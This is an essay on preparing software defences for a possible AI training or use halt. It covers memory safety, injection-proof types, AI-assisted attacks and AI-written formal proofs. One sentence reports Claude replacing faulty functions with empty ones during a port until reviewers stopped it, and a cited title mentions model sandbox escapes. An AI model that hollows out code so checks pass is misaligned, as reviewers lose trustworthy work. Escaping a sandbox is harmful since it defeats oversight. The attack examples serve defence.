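A fix to the shared code also doesn't reach everyone at once. Rust normally copies the parts of the standard library that a program needs into the finished program, so after a fix to the library, developers have to rebuild every affected program and users have to install the new version. By contrast, a fix to a C library that many programs share on one computer can reach all of them in a single update. Fixing a compiler bug can also create work, because the corrected compiler may reject programs that it used to accept.

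There are also too few people to check and fix bugs. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers on the logic-bug study, isn't a Rust expert, so he asked developers who knew the language to check the compiler counterexample before he filed it. Other candidates are still waiting to be checked, to avoid flooding the Rust project with poor reports. Like much open-source software, the compiler has a backlog of open issues, so paying for more developers would help its users more than another few dozen bug reports would.

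For memory errors, the hopeful interpretation is closer to the truth. Rust greatly reduces the amount of code that has to be searched and makes most of the remaining flaws hard to reach, though some bug hunting is still needed. It would also make it easier to allow exceptions to a halt on use. A government could let the teams behind Rust's compiler, its standard library and the Linux verifier keep supervised access to a strong model, which would be far easier than arranging the same access for the maintainers of every C library in use.

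## Injection and logic flaws, which memory safety does not remove

Even a perfect Rust compiler would leave a program open to many kinds of attack. It wouldn't detect that a web shop shows one customer another customer's invoices, or that a router runs commands a stranger typed into a form. How much Rust would help defenders during a halt therefore depends on how common such flaws are and whether other engineering methods can prevent them.

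### The mix in three populations

The broadest population is everything that anyone publishes. Each year MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue, ranks types of flaw by how often they occur and how severe they are on average. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) puts the number of records behind the latest ranking at 39,080. The top four places in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) have nothing to do with memory:

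1. Cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs inside a web page that somebody else is viewing.
2. SQL injection, where an attacker's text changes a command to a database.
3. Cross-site request forgery, where a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site they are logged in to.
4. Missing authorisation, where the program never checks whether a user is allowed to do something.

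The highest-ranked memory error, out-of-bounds write, is fifth, down from second a year earlier. Three narrower kinds of buffer overflow joined the list in 2025, so some of the drop may come from analysts using more precise labels rather than from programmers making fewer such errors.

The second population is flaws that attackers are known to have used. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) analyses 182 records from CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities for the year to June 2025. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) gives a count for each of the ten leading weakness types, and the counts add up to 104.

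The third is zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 of them in 2025, of which roughly 35 per cent were memory errors.

| Population | Size | Memory errors | Other leading types |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published flaws | 39,080 | 3 of the top 10 types, the highest in 5th place | Cross-site scripting, SQL injection, request forgery, missing authorisation |
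| Known exploited flaws, ten leading types | 104 | 32 (31%) | Injection 34 (33%), access control 17 (16%), unsafe handling of stored objects 11, file paths 10 |
| Zero-days used in 2025 | 90 | About 35% | Command injection, login bypasses, design flaws |

Attackers exploit very few published flaws. The 182 exploited records amount to about one for every 215 in MITRE's larger dataset, close to the 0.5 per cent that Bradley and Sastry assume in their case for rewriting old C code.

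Attackers also prefer different types of flaw from those published most often. Missing authorisation ranks fourth among published flaws but has no entries among the exploited ones, and SQL injection, which ranks second, has only four. Operating-system command injection ranks ninth among published flaws and first among exploited ones, with 20 entries. It lets an attacker run commands immediately, without the careful work usually needed to exploit a memory error.

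Some of this difference may arise because some exploits are harder to detect than others. MITRE warns that exploits involving permissions can be hard to detect, because the attacker's request may look valid. The true share of access-control flaws among exploited vulnerabilities could therefore be higher than 16 per cent, and the share of memory errors lower than 31 per cent.

### Where the 70 per cent figure applies

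The 70 per cent figure for memory errors cited in the case for government roadmaps came from Microsoft and Chromium, whose products were mostly written in C and C++. An industry-wide average also has to include software such as Java payroll systems, where the share of memory errors will be close to zero.

The zero-day figures show how such an average can arise. Of the 90 flaws, 47 were in end-user products, such as operating systems, phones and browsers, and 43 were in enterprise products. If memory errors made up 70 per cent of the first group and none of the second, there would be 33 of them, or 37 per cent of the total, close to the 35 per cent that Charrier and colleagues report. The real split is surely less clear-cut, but they do say that use after free was a leading way into browsers and operating-system kernels, while command injection and flawed permission checks were common in enterprise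 appliances.

The value of memory safety depends on who needs protection. A journalist whose phone is a target for spyware has a lot to gain from it, more than a hospital worried about criminals getting in through its remote-access gateway. Charrier and colleagues found 14 zero-days in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers and security appliances, and think this is an undercount because most of these devices can't run the usual monitoring software.

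Memory safety could address about a third of exploited flaws, which is still a lot for one remedy. That share is a problem only for plans that assumed 70 per cent.

### Turning injection into a compiler error

Injection happens when a program builds a command by joining its own text to a stranger's. This line of Go looks up an account balance:

```go
db.Query("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
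```

If a visitor gives their name as `x' OR 'a' = 'a`, the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = 'x' OR 'a' = 'a'
```

The second condition is true for every row, so the visitor gets everybody's balance. Go is a memory-safe language, and the program has not broken any of its rules.

The remedy is old and simple. The programmer puts a question mark where the name should go and passes the name separately:

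```go
db.Query("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?", name)
```

The database now treats the apostrophes as characters in a strange name rather than as part of the command. But programmers have to remember to write commands this way every time, and in a large company somebody will forget. The compiler accepts both versions because it treats both commands as text.

A special type lets the compiler tell them apart. Suppose the company writes a small package like this:

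```go
package safesql

type literal string
type Query struct{ text string }

func New(text literal) Query { return Query{string(text)} }
```

It then allows programmers to reach the database only through a function that takes a `Query`. The type `literal` begins with a lower-case letter, which in Go means that code outside the package can't refer to it by name. Go will convert text to this type automatically if the text is written out in the source code, but it won't convert the contents of an ordinary text variable. Elsewhere in the program, the two versions now have different fates:

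```go
safesql.New("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?")

// the compiler rejects this line
safesql.New("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

Visitors can't write in the company's source code, so their text can't become part of the command. A determined programmer could get around the rule with Go's more obscure features, but hardly anyone would do that by accident.

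Real programs need a few exceptions. If users can sort a table by any column, the column's name has to be part of the command, because a question mark can't stand in for it. The programmer can usually have the program choose from a fixed list of commands. For the rare cases where that won't work, the package can offer a clearly named function that skips the check, and reviewers can search for it as they search for `unsafe` in Rust.

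The same idea works for web pages. A page accepts only values of a special HTML type, and a visitor's comment is normally converted to that type by a function that replaces `<` with `&lt;`. The browser then displays `<script>` as text instead of running it. HTML is harder than SQL because the right treatment depends on where the text goes. A comment, a link and a piece of JavaScript each need different treatment, so it is best to leave the choice to a template system that tracks the position.

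Google has used safe types like these across its own web applications and has published Go libraries for SQL and HTML. It says it has decades of experience dealing, at scale, with large classes of vulnerabilities that were once about as common as memory errors, and it now cites that success as a reason to adopt memory-safe languages. This is Google's general assessment of its own code, and outsiders can't check it as easily as Android's yearly counts, so it is weaker evidence of the size of the effect. The mechanism is much less doubtful, because code that doesn't compile can't be released to users.

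Cross-site scripting and SQL injection are still widespread in the rest of the industry and hold the top two places in MITRE's ranking. Many web frameworks clean up a visitor's text by default, but they also let programmers insert raw HTML as an ordinary string, which makes cross-site scripting possible again. In 2007 MITRE called flaws "unforgivable" if they came from a well-documented mistake and were trivial to exploit. According to Help Net Security, CISA found in its review that three of today's ten most common types of flaw would have met that description.

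Safe types suit a training halt well because they need no AI, they work in the program's existing language, and the compiler lists every line that has to change. If a company had 2,000 database calls and spent 15 minutes changing each one (both figures are invented), the work would take 500 hours, or about three months for one programmer. That is far less time than a rewrite in Rust would take, and the changes remove old flaws as well as preventing new ones.

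### How many exploited flaws design could prevent

A library can also prevent several other leading types of flaw by enforcing a general rule. In a typical command injection, a router's settings page takes an address such as `8.8.8.8`, adds it to a `ping` command and passes the whole line to the system's command interpreter. If an attacker enters `8.8.8.8; reboot`, the interpreter runs both commands. A function that takes the program's name and each input separately, and runs the program without the interpreter, prevents this. The programmer still has to watch for inputs that begin with a hyphen, which `ping` might treat as options.

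In path traversal, an attacker requests a path such as `../../passwords` to reach a file outside the folder that the program meant to share. A file-opening function restricted to that folder can block such requests. Some programs also rebuild complex objects from data they receive, and an attacker can send data that makes the program build an object that runs code. Programs can avoid this by accepting only a plain data format that cannot describe such objects.

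Applied to the ten leading types of exploited flaw, these methods add up as follows.

| Method | Flaws addressed, out of 104 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | 32 | 31% |
| Safe types and commands for injection | 34 | 63% |
| Restricted file access and plain data formats | 21 | 84% |
| None of these (access control) | 17 | |

The 84 per cent is an upper limit, because it assumes that everyone uses each method everywhere and that no method ever fails. Code injection, which accounts for seven of the 34 injection flaws, sometimes involves misuse of a feature that exists to run code, and a safe type can do little to prevent that. The ten leading types of flaw also leave out many of the 182 exploited records. If design could prevent none of the flaws in those remaining records, the preventable share of all 182 would be about 48 per cent.

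Even the low figure is well above what memory safety alone could achieve. A government that wants to prepare for a halt should therefore ask software makers for safe database and command functions as well as a memory-safety roadmap. The roadmap may be less useful than the safe functions for a company whose products are already written in Java or Go.

### Missing permission checks

Consider a function that shows an invoice to a customer who has logged in:

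```go
func showInvoice(user User, id int) Invoice {
    return database.Invoice(id)
}
```

A customer viewing invoice 1041 changes the number in the web address to 1042 and gets someone else's invoice, because the function that fetches invoices receives the user's identity but never uses it. Compilers don't catch this error because the language has no rule about who may read invoice 1042. Those rules depend on the business. A customer may see their own invoices, an accountant may see all of them, and an accountant who left last week should see none.

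Such flaws are rising in MITRE's ranking. In a year, missing authorisation went from ninth to fourth, and the invoice mistake, which MITRE lists separately as a bypass through a user-controlled key, went from 30th to 24th. Xygeni's *The CWE Top 25*, a security company's commentary, links the rise in authorisation flaws to programs that consist of many small services, where a check that used to be in one place now has to be in hundreds.

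Safe defaults can prevent flaws that arise when a programmer forgets to set an access rule. For example, a web framework can refuse to serve any page until the programmer has declared who may see it. If the programmer forgets, legitimate users get an error and complain, and the team fixes the mistake within a day. If the framework instead serves every page by default, legitimate users see nothing wrong and only an attacker notices the mistake. Refusing by default would help most with missing authentication, where a program lets people use an important function without logging in. Missing authentication accounts for 11 of the 17 exploited access-control flaws in the table.

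Central authorisation goes further by moving the check into the code that loads the data. If the only function that loads an invoice is `database.Invoice(user, id)`, and that function applies the company's rules, a developer who adds a new page can't skip the check. A reviewer can then read one set of rules instead of hundreds of scattered conditions.

Both methods have limits. A central check enforces whatever rule it has, including a wrong one. If the rule lets everyone on a client company's account read the company's invoices, an outside contractor added to the account can read them too, on every page that shows them. And when the default is to refuse access, a programmer in a hurry may get annoyed and open a page to everyone.

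The remaining six of the 17 exploited access-control flaws let the attacker bypass the login through another route, such as an old interface the developers had forgotten. A central check does not protect such routes, because they don't pass through it.

Some logic flaws involve only steps that the customer is allowed to take. A shop might let a customer return the same item twice, or a bank might let two simultaneous transfers spend the same money. Charrier and colleagues point out that flaws in a system's intended logic are harder for its maker to detect, because the software is behaving as designed.

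There is no good substitute for having a person or a model find these flaws by reading the code and working out what it is supposed to do. Better design still makes them easier to find. Claude Mythos 5 found far more logic bugs when researchers told it which rule the code broke, and a company with central authorisation has already written down many of its rules.

### What AI-assisted attackers have used so far

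On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks carried out with AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), a CyberScoop article, describes the tools as "agentic offensive frameworks". These frameworks guide an AI model through an attack and were originally written to test an organisation's defences. The attackers combine them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models.

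NCSC officials wrote that good security practice, including zero trust, could prevent nearly everything they had seen. A zero-trust network checks every request instead of trusting those that come from inside. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that none of the weaknesses were new. Agents can find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

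AI models that reached real systems during security tests over the summer mostly got in by similarly basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

If the attackers didn't need unknown flaws, finding more of them would not have stopped the attacks. A halt would therefore weaken defences against this kind of attacker less than the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities suggests. Unpatched known flaws are a more pressing problem. SecurityWeek reports that 94 of the flaws CISA added to its catalogue in 2025 had been public since 2024 or earlier, the oldest since 2007. Help Net Security reports that CISA, in its review of 2024 and 2025, attributed most break-ins to opportunistic criminals scanning for known flaws.

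The surge in AI-found vulnerabilities doesn't yet seem to have led to much more exploitation. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in a single month this autumn, but experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation when the NCSC's chief executive gave that figure in early November, Martin reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

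The NCSC's finding does little to support the case for Rust either, since no programming language can revoke a forgotten key. It better supports safe defaults and injection-proof types. Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker only told an AI agent to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a SQL injection flaw. A type like `Query` would have stopped that flaw when the programmer wrote the code.

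The case also points to a gap in all three populations. Organisations write a lot of web software for their own use, and flaws in it rarely get a CVE record because nobody else runs the program. Projects that hunt for bugs in widely used software don't cover it either. If the flaw in Argentina was in software of this kind, neither MITRE's lists nor a project like Project Glasswing would have picked it up. Counts of published flaws therefore probably understate how common injection and missing permission checks are, and how much design can do about them.

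"Can prevent" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because many organisations still don't follow advice about patches and passwords that they have heard many times. Some have too few staff, and installing patches has its own risks. Johnson mentions recent outages in the US that appear to come partly from the rush to patch AI-found vulnerabilities. In SiliconANGLE's *Safer software construction counters AI-driven threats* (2026), Microsoft's David Weston argues that even faster patching leaves attackers time to exploit flaws, and that companies should use the productivity they gain from AI to build safer software. This makes sense for customers too, since a hospital with two IT staff will never do everything the NCSC recommends, but it can buy products that update themselves and refuse access by default.

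The finding probably leaves out the most skilled attackers, because the NCSC can describe only attacks that somebody noticed. The current frameworks are easy to detect, but spies and spyware companies work more quietly, and Charrier and colleagues' 90 zero-days show that they use unknown flaws. For the targets of these attackers, bug hunting and memory safety matter more than the NCSC's experience suggests.

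It may also go out of date quickly. On 1 December, a week after the finding, the NCSC said AI had taken "a significant step up in cyber capability". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, a simulated network with no planted flaw. Criminals with models like these may stop relying on forgotten keys.

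A training halt would slow that change, though open models could still catch up with today's best models. Meanwhile, defenders could patch known flaws, remove old keys and convert their database calls without better models than they already have. Most of this work needs no model at all, so even a halt on using models would not prevent it.

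## Proving code free of crashes: the 123-library experiment

Rust's ownership rules and safe types for database commands each prevent a few kinds of mistake. Formal verification can prevent any mistake that somebody can define exactly, because it produces a machine-checked proof that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. For decades hardly anyone could afford it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

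### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

All 123 libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects. A library is only a collection of functions, so somebody has to write a short piece of code that passes the fuzzer's bytes to one of them:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse_document(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

A library may have several entry points. A fuzzer can never try every input, however long it runs. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs of just 16 bytes, and a fuzzer testing a million a second would need about 10²⁵ years to get through them.

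Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into statements about all inputs at once. For each compiled program *P*, Claude had to prove that

for every input *x* smaller than 64 MB, *P*(*x*) exits normally.

A normal exit means no crashes, memory errors or failed assertions (checks that developers add to stop a program when something goes wrong). Nobody had to write a new specification for each library, because the fuzz test already shows how to call the library and what counts as a failure. Claude proved the statement for 239 entry points, about two per library.

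The C function `read_name`, which copies a name from a network message into a 16-byte array, shows how a proof can cover so many inputs. Its loop writes to `name[i]`, which is safe only if `i` is below 16. Inside the loop `i` is always below `length`, but nothing limits `length`, so the proof fails at the write that can overflow the array. If a developer adds a line that returns early when `length` is more than 16, every write is in range whatever the message contains, because `i` starts at 0, only goes up, and stays below `length`, which is now at most 16.

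A full proof needs an argument like this for every memory access in the program, so it is very long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The total was about 180 million lines.

### Machine code and the Rocq checker

The proofs are about compiled machine instructions rather than source code, so people don't have to trust the compiler. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that compilers have many bugs, and that a proof about source code needs a separate mathematical description of each programming language. All compiled programs for one kind of processor can share a single description. Anthropic and Theorem chose RISC-V, which has a fairly simple set of instructions.

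Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a program for checking mathematical arguments. Rocq's core, the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the ones before. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proof one of the best uses for language models. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Nobody needs to read the 180 million lines, but people need to read the statement that Claude proved and the description of the machine.

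A proof attempt may fail because the program has a bug, because the program is correct but the model hasn't found the right argument, or because the program depends on a condition that the statement being proved leaves out. An input that crashes the program confirms that it has a bug. Some targets were never proved, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications so that others can try.

Failed proofs exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was CVE-2026-56132, a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. OpenNET reports that the bugs also included logic errors. Claude wrote fixes and could then prove the corrected code.

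A proof about a corrected library helps users only after maintainers release the fix. EconoTimes reports that the published proofs include those for targets that needed no changes, and users can benefit from these immediately.

A bad fix could also satisfy the theorem. If `parse_document` returned immediately without reading anything, it would never crash, and the proof would be easy. This is a realistic worry because Claude replaced faulty functions with empty ones during the Bun port until its reviewers stopped it. Projects still need ordinary tests to confirm that a repaired library works correctly.

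### What the theorem leaves out

Exiting normally is a much weaker property than being correct. An image decoder that turned every picture black would pass. An encryption library that accepted a forged certificate, as wolfSSL did before Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw, would also pass if it didn't crash.

The theorem is still stronger than what Rust's compiler guarantees. A failed bounds check can stop a Rust program, but the theorem rules out that kind of stop too, at least for the entry points it covers.

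Those entry points also limit the result, because an application might call a function that no fuzz test uses, or call the same functions in a different order. By 2024, Google had credited OSS-Fuzz with helping to fix vulnerabilities in 850 projects, and 123 libraries are only about a seventh of that number.

The environment is also simpler than a real computer. Anthropic and Theorem modelled each program as a single-threaded process with a fixed amount of memory, running on RISC-V with a mathematical description of Linux. A real application often runs several threads at once, and one thread may free memory that another is still using. The proofs don't cover such errors or hardware that misbehaves. They also assume static linking, where the program contains its own copy of every library it uses, but most programs load shared libraries when they start.

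Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that few people run these libraries on RISC-V. Most use x86 or Arm processors with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, instead of the simpler musl library used in the experiment. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much harder it is to verify code for x86 and glibc. The function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in musl on RISC-V. The glibc version used on Leip's x86 machine has 316, including 45 jumps.

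Leip's team began in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had proved a property of one complete x86 program that uses glibc. The proof assumes a particular processor and that requests to the operating system for memory always succeed, and it does not rule out a crash during glibc's start-up. This is impressive for six weeks' work, but far short of proving 123 libraries free of crashes.

For most users, the RISC-V proofs are strong evidence but not a guarantee. An ordinary buffer overflow in the C source would normally show up on both kinds of processor, so the attempt to prove the RISC-V version would have failed. The evidence is weaker for libraries that use hand-written machine code on x86, because the RISC-V version doesn't contain that code.

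### The fall in cost since seL4

seL4, a small operating-system kernel, is the usual benchmark for how much work verification takes. Its proof shows that the C code does what a detailed specification requires. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of Kleppmann's post, puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Langley (2026) notes in *We have proof automation now* that the engineers spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the kernel.

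That is 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that pace, the proofs for the 123 libraries would have taken 18,000 person-years. The comparison overstates Claude's achievement, because seL4's engineers proved a much deeper property and had good reasons to keep their proofs short. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, Claude still did 180 person-years of work in a few weeks.

Models can also prove deeper properties than freedom from crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind verified libsignal, the code behind the Signal messaging app's encryption, as compiled for Arm processors. The agents proved, for example, that the people in a conversation can authenticate each other and that stealing a key doesn't expose earlier messages, neither of which a memory-safe language could guarantee.

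*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) deals with a much larger program, the one that runs nearly all Python code. Claude Opus 5.5 copied the program's functions line by line into Lean, a proof language similar to Rocq, and tested each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for flaws that let ordinary Python code crash the program or corrupt its memory. The proofs are about the copies, so if the tests missed a copying mistake, a proof might not hold for the real program.

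| Project | Code covered | Size of the proof | Main property |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | The kernel follows its specification |
| 123 libraries | 239 entry points | About 180 million lines | Normal exit for every input under 64 MB |
| Signal | Key exchange and message encryption | About 6.5 million lines | Secrecy and authentication |
| CPython | 4,071 functions, 16% of the program | 613,318 lines, including the copies | Varies by function |

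### Proof instead of patching

*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, argues for moving from bug hunting to proof. Mozilla had just fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month with the help of AI, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois finds this alarming because an attacker needs only one good bug, while defenders have to find all of them and can't know when they have finished. If security depends on who has the better bug-hunting model, Galois expects defenders to lose. Once a property of the code has been proved, there are no bugs violating that property left for either side to find.

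This argument is sound for small, critical components such as memory isolation, access control and the boundaries around encryption, which are Galois' own examples. It is much less convincing for Firefox, because nobody has a full specification of a browser and most of the proofs so far cover programs that are tiny by comparison. Galois itself describes the existing verification tools as fragmented and hard to deploy at the necessary scale.

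*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* considers it a lower-risk bet to verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for getting the verified code adopted. It recommends other measures for larger programs and for faster results. This more modest plan fits the evidence better than a general move from patching to proof, because libraries that read untrusted files are small enough to verify, and one proof can protect every product that includes the library.

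### Who checks the specification

Crash freedom is easier to state than most properties people want from software. To prove that a web shop protects its customers' invoices, for example, somebody must first write a rule for who may access them, and the proof can succeed even if that rule is wrong.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is writing specifications and models. In one case they discuss, an Anthropic manager asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise some of the company's code, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but finding them did not establish that the rest of the code was correct, because Claude had also chosen what to prove.

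For Signal, the 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. At an invented rate of 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 130 hours to check the trusted part, compared with 32,500 hours for the full proof. Even so, a volunteer project may not have 130 hours of an expert's time.

Keles argues more broadly that people trusted older verified systems such as seL4 partly because other researchers had spent years examining them and building on them, and those systems still had bugs. AI has now made verified software so common that researchers can't examine it all as closely. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to say which properties they have proved about which program, and on what assumptions. Buyers should insist on this, because a supplier could otherwise prove something trivial and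 call its software verified.

Ordinary testing can help check the assumptions behind a proof. *Keel* (2026) describes a program that would run inside the Linux kernel and check proofs that eBPF programs are safe. Its developers proved that Keel itself is sound, then fuzzed it with about 64 million altered proofs, alongside an older checker that had no such proof. Fuzzing found five bugs in the older checker and caused no crash, hang or memory error in Keel. The test could have shown that the compiler or the real hardware behaved differently from the model, though it couldn't strengthen the proof itself. Keel also suggests a safer design for the eBPF verifier, in which Claude found more than 100 soundness bugs.

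### Keeping a proof up to date

A proof about compiled code applies to one exact program. If a developer corrects a spelling mistake in an error message and recompiles the library, the result is a different program, and somebody has to adapt the proof and run the checker again. Small changes may need little work, but a new data structure could invalidate thousands of proof steps.

The seL4 team organised its proofs carefully to make such repairs easier. Langley thinks this may matter much less now, because once a statement is right, how the proof works hardly matters as long as one exists. A model can write another proof. He adds that a very complicated proof can still make the checker use vast amounts of memory.

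This solution makes upkeep depend on AI. A 600,000-line proof for a single program is three times as long as the seL4 proof, and no volunteer will repair it by hand. Curl's developers merge about 11 changes a day. They could have a model update a proof for each release, but without a model they would have to abandon the proof or stop changing the code.

### Proof during a halt

Choosing Rust for new code needs no AI, but proving old C code free of crashes on this scale needs the same models as bug hunting. A government also can't ban models for bug hunting and leave them available to everyone for proofs, because an attacker could ask a model to prove a library safe and study the places where it can't finish the proof.

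A training-only halt would keep the cost of a proof near its present level. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an earlier test of Claude Code, the model could complete many steps but needed an expert to guide it through the whole project. By November 2026, Google DeepMind's agents were writing the proofs on their own, while people mainly guided the specifications. A halt at the earlier stage would probably have made the 123-library experiment impossible, and a halt now might also prevent proofs for programs that have many threads or are the size of a browser.

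Costs could still fall somewhat, because tools can improve without better models. Leip's team built its description of the x86 processor to be reusable, so the next program won't need a new one. Beyond the 123 libraries, there is also a lot left to do at today's level of skill, starting with the other projects in OSS-Fuzz and the processors that people actually use.

Writing proofs may be the best use of a frozen model. A proved property holds against any future model as long as its assumptions are true, unlike the results of a bug hunt. Proofs that defenders finish during the halt would therefore keep their value after training resumes.

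A halt on use would stop nearly all new proofs of this kind. The finished ones would remain valid, and anyone could check them again, since Rocq runs on an ordinary computer without AI. But maintainers who fixed a logic flaw that the proof didn't cover would lose the proof. Most should fix the flaw anyway, which would slowly shrink the number of proved programs in use. Rust's guarantee lasts better in code that changes often, because the compiler checks every new version automatically.

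A government that expects such a halt should therefore pay first for proofs of small libraries that rarely change. Claude has proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows a standard published in 1996. Code like this may need no significant edits for years, so its proof could stay valid through even a long halt.

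## How much of the lost bug hunting prevention could replace

Proofs, Rust and safer database functions each cover part of what bug-hunting models do, and they work at very different speeds. The table compares the main methods. Variant (a) stops only the training of new models, while variant (b) also restricts the use of existing ones.

| Method | Flaws it deals with | Speed | Main cost | Halt on training (a) | Halt on use (b) |
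|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI bug hunting | All kinds, most reliably memory errors | Days to find, often months to fix | Under $20,000 per thousand runs on OpenBSD, plus human review and repair | Continues with today's models | Largely stops |
| Rust for new code | Nearly all memory errors in that code | Years | Staff training, two languages to maintain | Needs no AI | Needs no AI |
| AI-assisted rewriting in Rust | Nearly all memory errors in the old code | Weeks for a program with good tests | Under $1 a line for AI, plus engineers | Continues | Large rewrites stop |
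| Hardened libraries and allocators | Many memory errors, which stay but are harder to exploit | About a year | 0.3% slower services at Google | Needs no AI | Needs no AI |
| Memory tagging and CHERI | Most memory errors, which stay but are harder to exploit | 4 to 20 years, as owners replace devices | New chips | Needs no AI | Needs no AI |
| Safe types and safe defaults | Injection and forgotten permission checks | Months | Editing every database call and page | Needs no AI | Needs no AI |
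| Machine-checked proofs | Every breach of the proved property | Weeks for small libraries | AI use, expert review of specifications | Continues with today's models | New proofs nearly stop |

Rewriting and proof are the quickest ways to remove memory errors from old code without finding them one by one, and a halt on AI use would stop most of both. Without AI, proof is impractical for all but small programs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates that the effort grows with the square of a program's size. seL4 took 20 person-years for about 10,000 lines, so by that estimate a program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years, or 200 if AI made the work ten times faster.

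### The stock equation

Prevention and bug hunting can both be measured by their effect on the number of vulnerabilities in deployed code. The estimate below is an original illustration that uses round numbers as inputs, not a published forecast.

Before the halt, an inflow of *a* flaws a year and a mean lifetime of *L* years hold the stock steady at *S*₀ = *aL*. On the first day of the halt, prevention cuts the inflow to *fa*, where *f* is the share of the old inflow that remains. The stock then changes at the rate

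d*S*/d*t* = *fa* − *S*/*L*

and eventually settles at *faL*, which equals *fS*₀. The excess over that level starts at (1 − *f*)*S*₀ and shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, so it decays exponentially:

*S*(*t*) = *S*₀[*f* + (1 − *f*) exp(−*t*/*L*)].

Suppose that *f* is 0.3, so prevention stops 70 per cent of new flaws, and that *L* is 2.5 years, the average Google used in its Android simulation. Now suppose instead that there is no halt, programmers add flaws at the old rate, and better models halve the mean lifetime to 1.25 years. The stock then settles at half its old level:

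*S*(*t*) = *S*₀[0.5 + 0.5 exp(−*t*/1.25)].

| Remaining stock, as a share of *S*₀ | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, no prevention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Halt with prevention | 77% | 61% | 51% | 39% | 30% |
| No halt, better hunting | 72% | 60% | 55% | 51% | 50% |
| No halt, better hunting and prevention | 53% | 32% | 23% | 17% | 15% |

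After one year, prevention has achieved 84 per cent of the reduction that better hunting would have brought, and after three years slightly more than 100 per cent.

The date when the two are level has a simple formula. Write *x* for exp(−*t*/2.5), so that exp(−*t*/1.25) is *x*². The two stocks are equal when

0.3 + 0.7*x* = 0.5 + 0.5*x*²,

which has the solutions *x* = 1 (the first day) and *x* = 0.4. The latter gives *t* = 2.5 × ln 2.5, or about 2.3 years. For any other *f* below 0.5, the date is *L* × ln(1/(1 − 2*f*)). If *f* is 0.5 or more, prevention never catches up.

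The 2.3-year figure makes prevention look slightly better than it is, because users are exposed to the larger stock of bugs in the meantime. Measured by total exposure since the first day, prevention catches up only after about four years.

A country that continues training can also adopt Rust. The last row of the table shows that after three years it would have 23 per cent of its old stock of bugs, against 51 per cent in a halt. Prevention can therefore make up for lost hunting, but a halt would still leave more bugs than continued training combined with prevention.

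The assumption that the next model would halve *L* is a guess, based on Mythos Preview causing roughly twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's internal test. Models are still improving. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported another improvement in November. Anthropic says language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026.

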